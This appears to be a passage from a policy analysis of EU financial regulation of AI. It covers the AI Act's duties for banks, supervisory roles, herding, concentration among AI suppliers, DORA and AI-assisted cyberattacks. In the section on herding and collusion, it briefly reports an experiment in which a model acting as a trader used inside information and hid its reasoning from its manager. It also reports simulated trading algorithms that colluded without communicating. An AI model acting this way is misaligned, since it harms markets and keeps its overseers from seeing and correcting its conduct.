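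The EBA checked how well the AI Act fits with financial law and sent the results to DG FISMA and DG CNECT on 21 November 2025. As Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* explains, the agency mapped the Act against existing rules for banks and payment firms. It sorted the Act's duties into those a firm can meet through financial law, those it can integrate into existing procedures, and those for which the Act provides neither option. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new EBA guidelines.

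The absence of contradictions between the AI Act and banking law is reassuring for banks, but the Act can still require things that banking law does not. Banks have no derogation from its rules on human oversight and data governance, although banking law contains related requirements. For instance, the Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, and a model can be biased even if it predicts losses accurately across a portfolio.

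Banks may also have the most to do on data governance. According to Linklaters, the ECB found only a few banks that applied data management standards effectively and adapted them to AI models. Insurers cannot rely on the EBA's mapping because it covers only banking and payments.

### A bank that buys a scoring model

If a bank buys a consumer-loan scoring model from a software company that is not a financial institution, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Their main duties are as follows.

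| Duty | Software company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and quality management | Runs both systems, with no financial derogation | Relies on its existing controls as a deployer |
| Data | Checks training and test data for quality and bias | Ensures that the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Designs the model so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent staff with authority to intervene; no derogation |
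| Monitoring | Tracks performance after the sale | Monitors use; compliance with banking governance rules is enough |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, with its banking records |
| Serious incidents | Reports them to the authority | Informs the company and the authority |
| Fundamental rights | Supplies information about the model's risks | Assesses the effect on borrowers before first use |
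| Borrowers | Explains the model to the bank in its instructions | Tells applicants about the system and, on request, explains its role in a decision |

The derogations help the bank but not the company that supplies its model. A bank that built the model itself would have the obligations of both provider and deployer, and could use the derogations for providers. A bank that buys the model still needs expertise, because its staff must understand the score well enough to overrule it.

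In its fundamental rights assessment, the bank must consider who could be harmed and what it would do about it. Many banks will already have assessed the same model under the GDPR, and the Omnibus lets them refer to that assessment or copy relevant parts. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also supports human oversight by letting borrowers ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated means. The AI Act requires human oversight whether or not the borrower asks for it.

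If the bank puts its own name on the model or modifies it substantially, the bank becomes the provider. Under the amended Article 25, the software company must then give the bank technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The European Parliament and Council exempted original providers that have clearly ruled out their products being turned into high-risk systems. A bank that breached a supplier's terms by using its general-purpose chatbot to score borrowers could therefore take on all the provider's duties without any right to the supplier's documents.

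### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. Article 74 normally gives this role to the national financial supervisor when a financial institution's high-risk system is directly connected with financial services. The supervisor would therefore check a bank's credit scoring, but probably not its recruitment software, which the Act lists as high-risk under a separate entry.

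Recital 158, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows a member state to choose another authority. It also suggests why the default makes sense, since supervisors can include AI checks in their existing procedures. An inspector already looking at how a bank approves loans could examine its scoring model on the same visit.

The ECB has no enforcement role under the Act, even for the large banks it supervises directly. National authorities must send it any findings that could matter for its prudential work. In an opinion on the Omnibus dated 13 March 2026, the ECB (2026) called close coordination with these authorities "essential", noting that it supervises banks' technology risk and that duties under the Act and prudential law may overlap. For instance, the ECB might accept a scoring model as technically sound while the national authority found that it discriminated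 and ordered changes. Both findings could be correct, and the bank would have to satisfy both authorities.

The Omnibus divided supervision further by giving the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The European Parliament and Council kept systems provided by financial institutions with their national supervisors where Article 74 applies. If an AI company built a credit-scoring system on its own model and sold it to a bank, the AI Office would oversee the company and the national supervisor would oversee the bank. An investigation into unfair credit refusals might need both authorities.

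A discrimination case against a bank might also involve an equality body or a data protection authority. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights request AI Act documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the firm if necessary. This spares banks duplicate requests, but it makes the other bodies rely on the financial supervisor for these documents, and the supervisor may have little experience with discrimination cases. The other bodies can still approach the bank directly where other laws allow it.

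The main forum for preventing conflicts is the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states and has a subgroup on financial services. The EBA committed to contributing to the subgroup after its mapping. Members can compare cases and work towards a common approach, but the Board only advises and cannot overrule a national authority that reads the Act differently.

### Older models and missing guidance

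When the high-risk duties take effect in December 2027, systems already in use, including scoring models, will be exempt until their design changes significantly. For credit scoring within the IRB approach, the European Commission would look to the banking rules on material model changes to judge what is significant. A bank could launch a model in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it made only minor adjustments. Borrowers could not easily tell which regime applied to them.

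Guidance on how the Act and financial law overlap is also incomplete. The European Commission promised this guidance in its March 2026 reply to Parliament, and the draft classification guidelines refer to further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. The Omnibus set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidance on overlaps with product safety law. It also required the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where equivalent product rules can replace AI Act duties. It gave banks and insurers no comparable mechanism and set no deadline for guidance on overlaps with financial law.

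## AI as a risk to financial stability

A financial system is stable when it keeps working through a shock, so that people can still make payments, borrow and insure themselves. AI could undermine this in three main ways. Firms with similar models may all sell the same assets at once, which economists call herding. Firms that rent AI from the same few suppliers may all lose it at the same time, a danger known as concentration risk. Criminals or hostile states may use AI to attack banks faster than the banks can respond.

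Herding and concentration can arise even when every firm chooses sensibly. A bank may have good reason to pick the best model on the market, but the financial system becomes more fragile if all its competitors pick the same one. In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors the financial system as a whole, published a report on AI by its scientific advisers. The ESRB (2025) analysed such effects as externalities, meaning costs that a firm imposes on others and so has little reason to avoid. Dealing with these effects falls largely to financial law, because the AI Act has other aims.

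### What DG FISMA asked

In its 2024 consultation, the European Commission asked respondents to rank eight risks, including market, liquidity and financial stability risks, by how much widespread AI use could worsen them. It then noted that many firms might rely on relatively few AI suppliers, and asked whether respondents saw a risk of "market concentration and/or herding behavior". The question was yes-or-no, so a "yes" did not show which of the two worried the respondent.

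DG FISMA asked securities firms more precise questions. It described herding as trading dominated by algorithms with similar calibrations, and asked whether AI had increased this risk. It also asked about machine-learning algorithms that interact unpredictably, which might collude in a way that amounts to market manipulation, or all stop trading when prices move unusually, so that buyers and sellers suddenly cannot find each other.

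DG FISMA recognised herding and concentration as risks early, although asking about them did not commit it to a view of how serious they were. It paid less attention to attackers. Its list of challenges mentioned that criminals might target a firm's AI systems, but not that they might use AI themselves.

### How the industry and investors answered

The FIA (2024), which represents the futures industry, answered jointly with its sister association for firms that trade with their own money. The two associations saw no sign that machine-learning algorithms were colluding. Their members mostly used machine learning to estimate a security's fair price, forecast volatility or tune parameters. People still tested the strategies, set their limits and made the critical decisions. The associations thought MiFID II and the market abuse rules already covered harmful interactions between algorithms. They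 conceded that market surveillance would have to adapt as AI trading spread, and that concentration risk might exist where few suppliers offered a product, especially for specialised uses.

The World Federation of Exchanges told the Commission that its members, as trusted third parties, were already scrutinising AI tools. Two years later, the federation drew attention to dependence on outside suppliers and to AI-enabled cyberattacks in its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide.

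BETTER FINANCE, an investors' group, was more worried. It expected the high cost of developing AI to leave the market to a few large companies. Financial firms would then trade, score borrowers and assess risk using similar algorithms with the same flaws. It feared that some suppliers would become too big to fail, and hoped that more specialised developers would enter the market. It also thought that ordinary investors might herd if they treated AI as the only objective guide. Supervisors could miss this herding if they looked only at professional traders, since a popular chatbot could give the same advice to customers of many brokers.

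### The rules on algorithmic trading

Since 2018, MiFID II has regulated algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. Article 17 sets duties for investment firms and Article 48 for trading venues, while Delegated Regulation 2017/589 specifies the firms' duties in more detail.

Before launching an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from its live systems. The algorithm must not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and it must keep working in stressed markets. The firm then launches it with preset caps on, for instance, the number of securities it trades or the size of its positions.

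Once the algorithm is live, pre-trade controls must block or cancel orders that fall outside a set price range or exceed a maximum value or volume, and must limit how many messages the firm sends to the exchange. Staff monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of the event. A "kill function" lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

Every year, the firm must assess its algorithms and controls. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Risk staff write a validation report, internal audit reviews it and senior management approves it.

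As a further safeguard, trading venues must be able to reject orders above set limits and to halt or constrain trading when a price moves sharply in a short time. In exceptional cases, they can cancel trades.

### Citigroup's sell order

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He made an input error and created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the notices that Britain's two financial regulators published in May 2024, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares on several European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

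Britain had kept the EU's rules on algorithmic trading after Brexit, so the Citigroup case is a fair test of them. The bank's pre-trade controls partly worked, and cancelling the order stopped the selling. But Citigroup had no hard block to reject the whole basket, and the trader could dismiss a pop-up with hundreds of warnings without scrolling through them. The bank's real-time monitoring was also too slow to escalate the alerts. The regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

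The bank sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended, even though the algorithm worked as designed. The limits around the algorithm failed, and the law already required them to be effective. DG FISMA can reasonably cite this as evidence that finance needed better enforcement more than new rules. In January 2024, ESMA and national supervisors began a joint review of how EU firms use pre-trade controls.

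### When no single algorithm fails

The Citigroup order was large enough for one firm's controls to catch. But twenty firms might use similar models, each with an order limit of €10 million. If bad news led each model to sell €5 million of the same bond fund, every order would be within its limit, although the sales would total €100 million. The firms might all have tested their models properly, but none could have included its competitors' secret algorithms in the test.

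A trading halt would still help, because the price triggers it, regardless of who caused the fall. It gives people time to think, but it cannot make them buy. EU rules require market makers to offer to buy and sell for part of the trading day, but this duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility. Each firm can therefore lawfully withdraw when its offers are most needed. The two associations for trading firms overstated the effect of these rules in arguing that the rules prevent simultaneous withdrawal from a stressed market.

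Collusion is harder still to detect. Algorithms that learn by trial and error may come to trade less aggressively, without communicating, because aggressive trading provokes rivals and lowers everyone's profits. Itay Goldstein of the University of Pennsylvania told the ECB's annual conference in 2026 that algorithms can also coordinate on a price path that creates a bubble and then a crash (reported by Koranyi and Canepa for Reuters). The EU's ban on market manipulation does not always require intent, so a supervisor could act against such trading. But it would first have to show whose orders had distorted the price, which is difficult because each firm's orders might look normal on their own.

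Whether AI systems behave alike also depends on their type. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with Q-learning algorithms and large language models. A Q-learning algorithm keeps an estimate *Q* of how well each action pays. In its simplest form, it updates the estimate after each payoff *r* by the rule *Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*), where *α* sets how fast it learns. If its estimate for staying invested is 1, *α* is 0.1 and it earns nothing, the estimate falls to 0.9. After enough poor payoffs, the estimate for staying invested falls below the estimate for leaving.

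The Q-learning algorithms coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run, in which each investor leaves because the others might. The language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved unpredictably and differently from one another. This weakens the assumption that more AI always means more herding, but it is only partly reassuring because supervisors cannot easily set limits for behaviour they cannot predict.

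Christine Lagarde, who heads the ECB and chairs the ESRB, discussed these risks in a speech on 1 October 2026, *Where AI risks meet* (ECB, 2026). *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that she cited simulated markets in which trading programs learned to collude without communicating. She also described an experiment in which a model acting as a trader used inside information and hid its reasoning from its manager. But the evidence for collusion comes mostly from simulations, and only 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

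### How much finance depends on shared suppliers

The risk from concentration among AI suppliers is less hypothetical. According to ECB President Christine Lagarde, nearly nine in ten of the large banks in the euro area already use generative AI, and Europe depends on a few frontier models from the United States and China. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few suppliers are adding to operational risk.

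The most detailed ECB study of AI adoption is Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), a special feature published with the review on 18 November. It combined recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, new research and a purpose-built indicator of companies' exposure to AI (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026). About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, some 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. On the chatbot site Claude.ai, automation rose from 27% to 39% of task-oriented interactions between January and August 2025.

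These figures are hard to compare because the 20% covers the whole economy and the surveys differ in their definitions, populations and questions. They also measure how many organisations use AI, which is weak evidence of how many would stop working if one supplier failed. The feature's main warning, which does not depend on these figures, is that two banks can share a risk even if one uses AI to score borrowers and the other to detect fraud, because both may rely on the same model or cloud company. The feature called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

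### What DORA requires of firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is the EU's main response to concentration risk. Under DORA, a financial firm that buys technology remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties. The firm must keep a register of its technology contracts. Before signing one for a critical or important function, it must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends too much on that supplier or closely connected companies.

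The contract must cover matters such as service levels, data location, help during incidents and termination rights. For critical or important functions, it must also give the firm and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and provide for a transition period if the relationship ends. The firm needs a documented and tested exit plan that identifies alternatives and lets it move to them without disrupting its business.

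These duties require each firm to assess its own dependence. If fifty banks independently name the same fallback provider, each bank's plan may look sound, even though that provider could not take on all fifty banks in a week.

### How the EU oversees critical suppliers

DORA lets the three ESAs directly oversee critical suppliers, which they identify using firms' registers. They consider how far a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. One ESA then becomes each critical supplier's lead overseer.

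On 18 November 2025, the ESAs published their first list, with 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, IBM and SAP. It also includes Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group's data business and FIS, which supply financial data or software. The others are Accenture, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services.

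The list contains no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Some listed groups, including Google, develop models, and cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models. Oversight can therefore cover part of the AI supply chain, but a bank that buys directly from a specialist developer may depend on a company with no lead overseer.

The lead overseer can demand information, investigate a supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes, for example to its security or its use of subcontractors. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months.

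Under DORA, the overseer cannot force a supplier to follow a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to accept it or explain its refusal, and the overseer can make an inadequate response public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is weakest against the most important suppliers, because cutting off hundreds of firms from a major cloud company could cause the disruption that DORA is supposed to prevent.

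### Exit plans and the cut-off of June 2026

In its March 2026 reply to Parliament, the European Commission said that DORA and other existing frameworks already addressed reliance on a few critical suppliers, and promised to keep monitoring it. Parliament had doubted that exit plans would work for AI models that suppliers host on their own systems.

Parliament's doubt is well founded. A bank that leaves a cloud company can usually take its data and much of its software with it, but it cannot take a proprietary model to which it rents access. It may have spent months writing instructions for that model and testing its answers. Because a replacement can respond differently to the same input, the bank would have to repeat many of the tests before relying on the new model for anything important.

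According to Lagarde, a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access in June 2026, abruptly cutting off Europe. Access to the general-use model returned weeks later. The other model remained available only to organisations that the US administration had vetted.

A contractual transition period offers little protection when a government order obliges the supplier to stop at once. DORA requires critical suppliers from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary there, but that subsidiary cannot guarantee access to a model that its parent company is forbidden to export. A second American supplier might face the same order. A bank would be safer with a model that it can run on its own computers, even a weaker one, or with staff who can still do the work by hand. DORA allows such a fallback but does not specifically require one.

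The Commission is right that DORA addresses concentration, in that firms must plan for it and supervisors can see much of it. But the law does not limit how many firms may depend on one supplier, and it cannot create alternative suppliers where none exist.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

By late 2026, cyberattacks had become the most urgent of these concerns. In November, Lagarde called cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest immediate worry for global finance (EconoTimes, *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance*, 2026). The EBA recommended stronger defences and recovery planning. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), a special feature in the ECB's November review, also examined the subject.

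In her October speech, Lagarde cited a test as evidence of rapid progress. The latest models completed all 32 steps of a simulated cyberattack, while models from late 2025 could complete only some of them. The ESRB has warned that the time between the first use of a security flaw and its widespread automated exploitation could fall from weeks to hours.

Cyberattacks that use AI agents can compound the risks from shared suppliers by turning a weakness in common software into a problem for the whole financial system. If many banks use the same program, an attacker could target them at the same time, and customers who cannot reach their money at one bank may rush to withdraw it from another.

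DORA covers much of the basic defence. Firms must protect their systems, maintain backups and plan their recovery. They must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Supervisors can also require important firms to undergo a realistic simulated attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years.

These rules do not depend on whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent, so technology-neutral law works reasonably well here. Its timetable is harder to defend, because within three years a bank could face several generations of attacking models that its last simulated attack did not cover. If an attack spreads in hours, a report the next day may also come too late to warn other firms. Lagarde said that authorities should ensure firms plan timely responses and work together when an attack could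 spread across the sector. DORA allows firms to share information about threats but does not require it.
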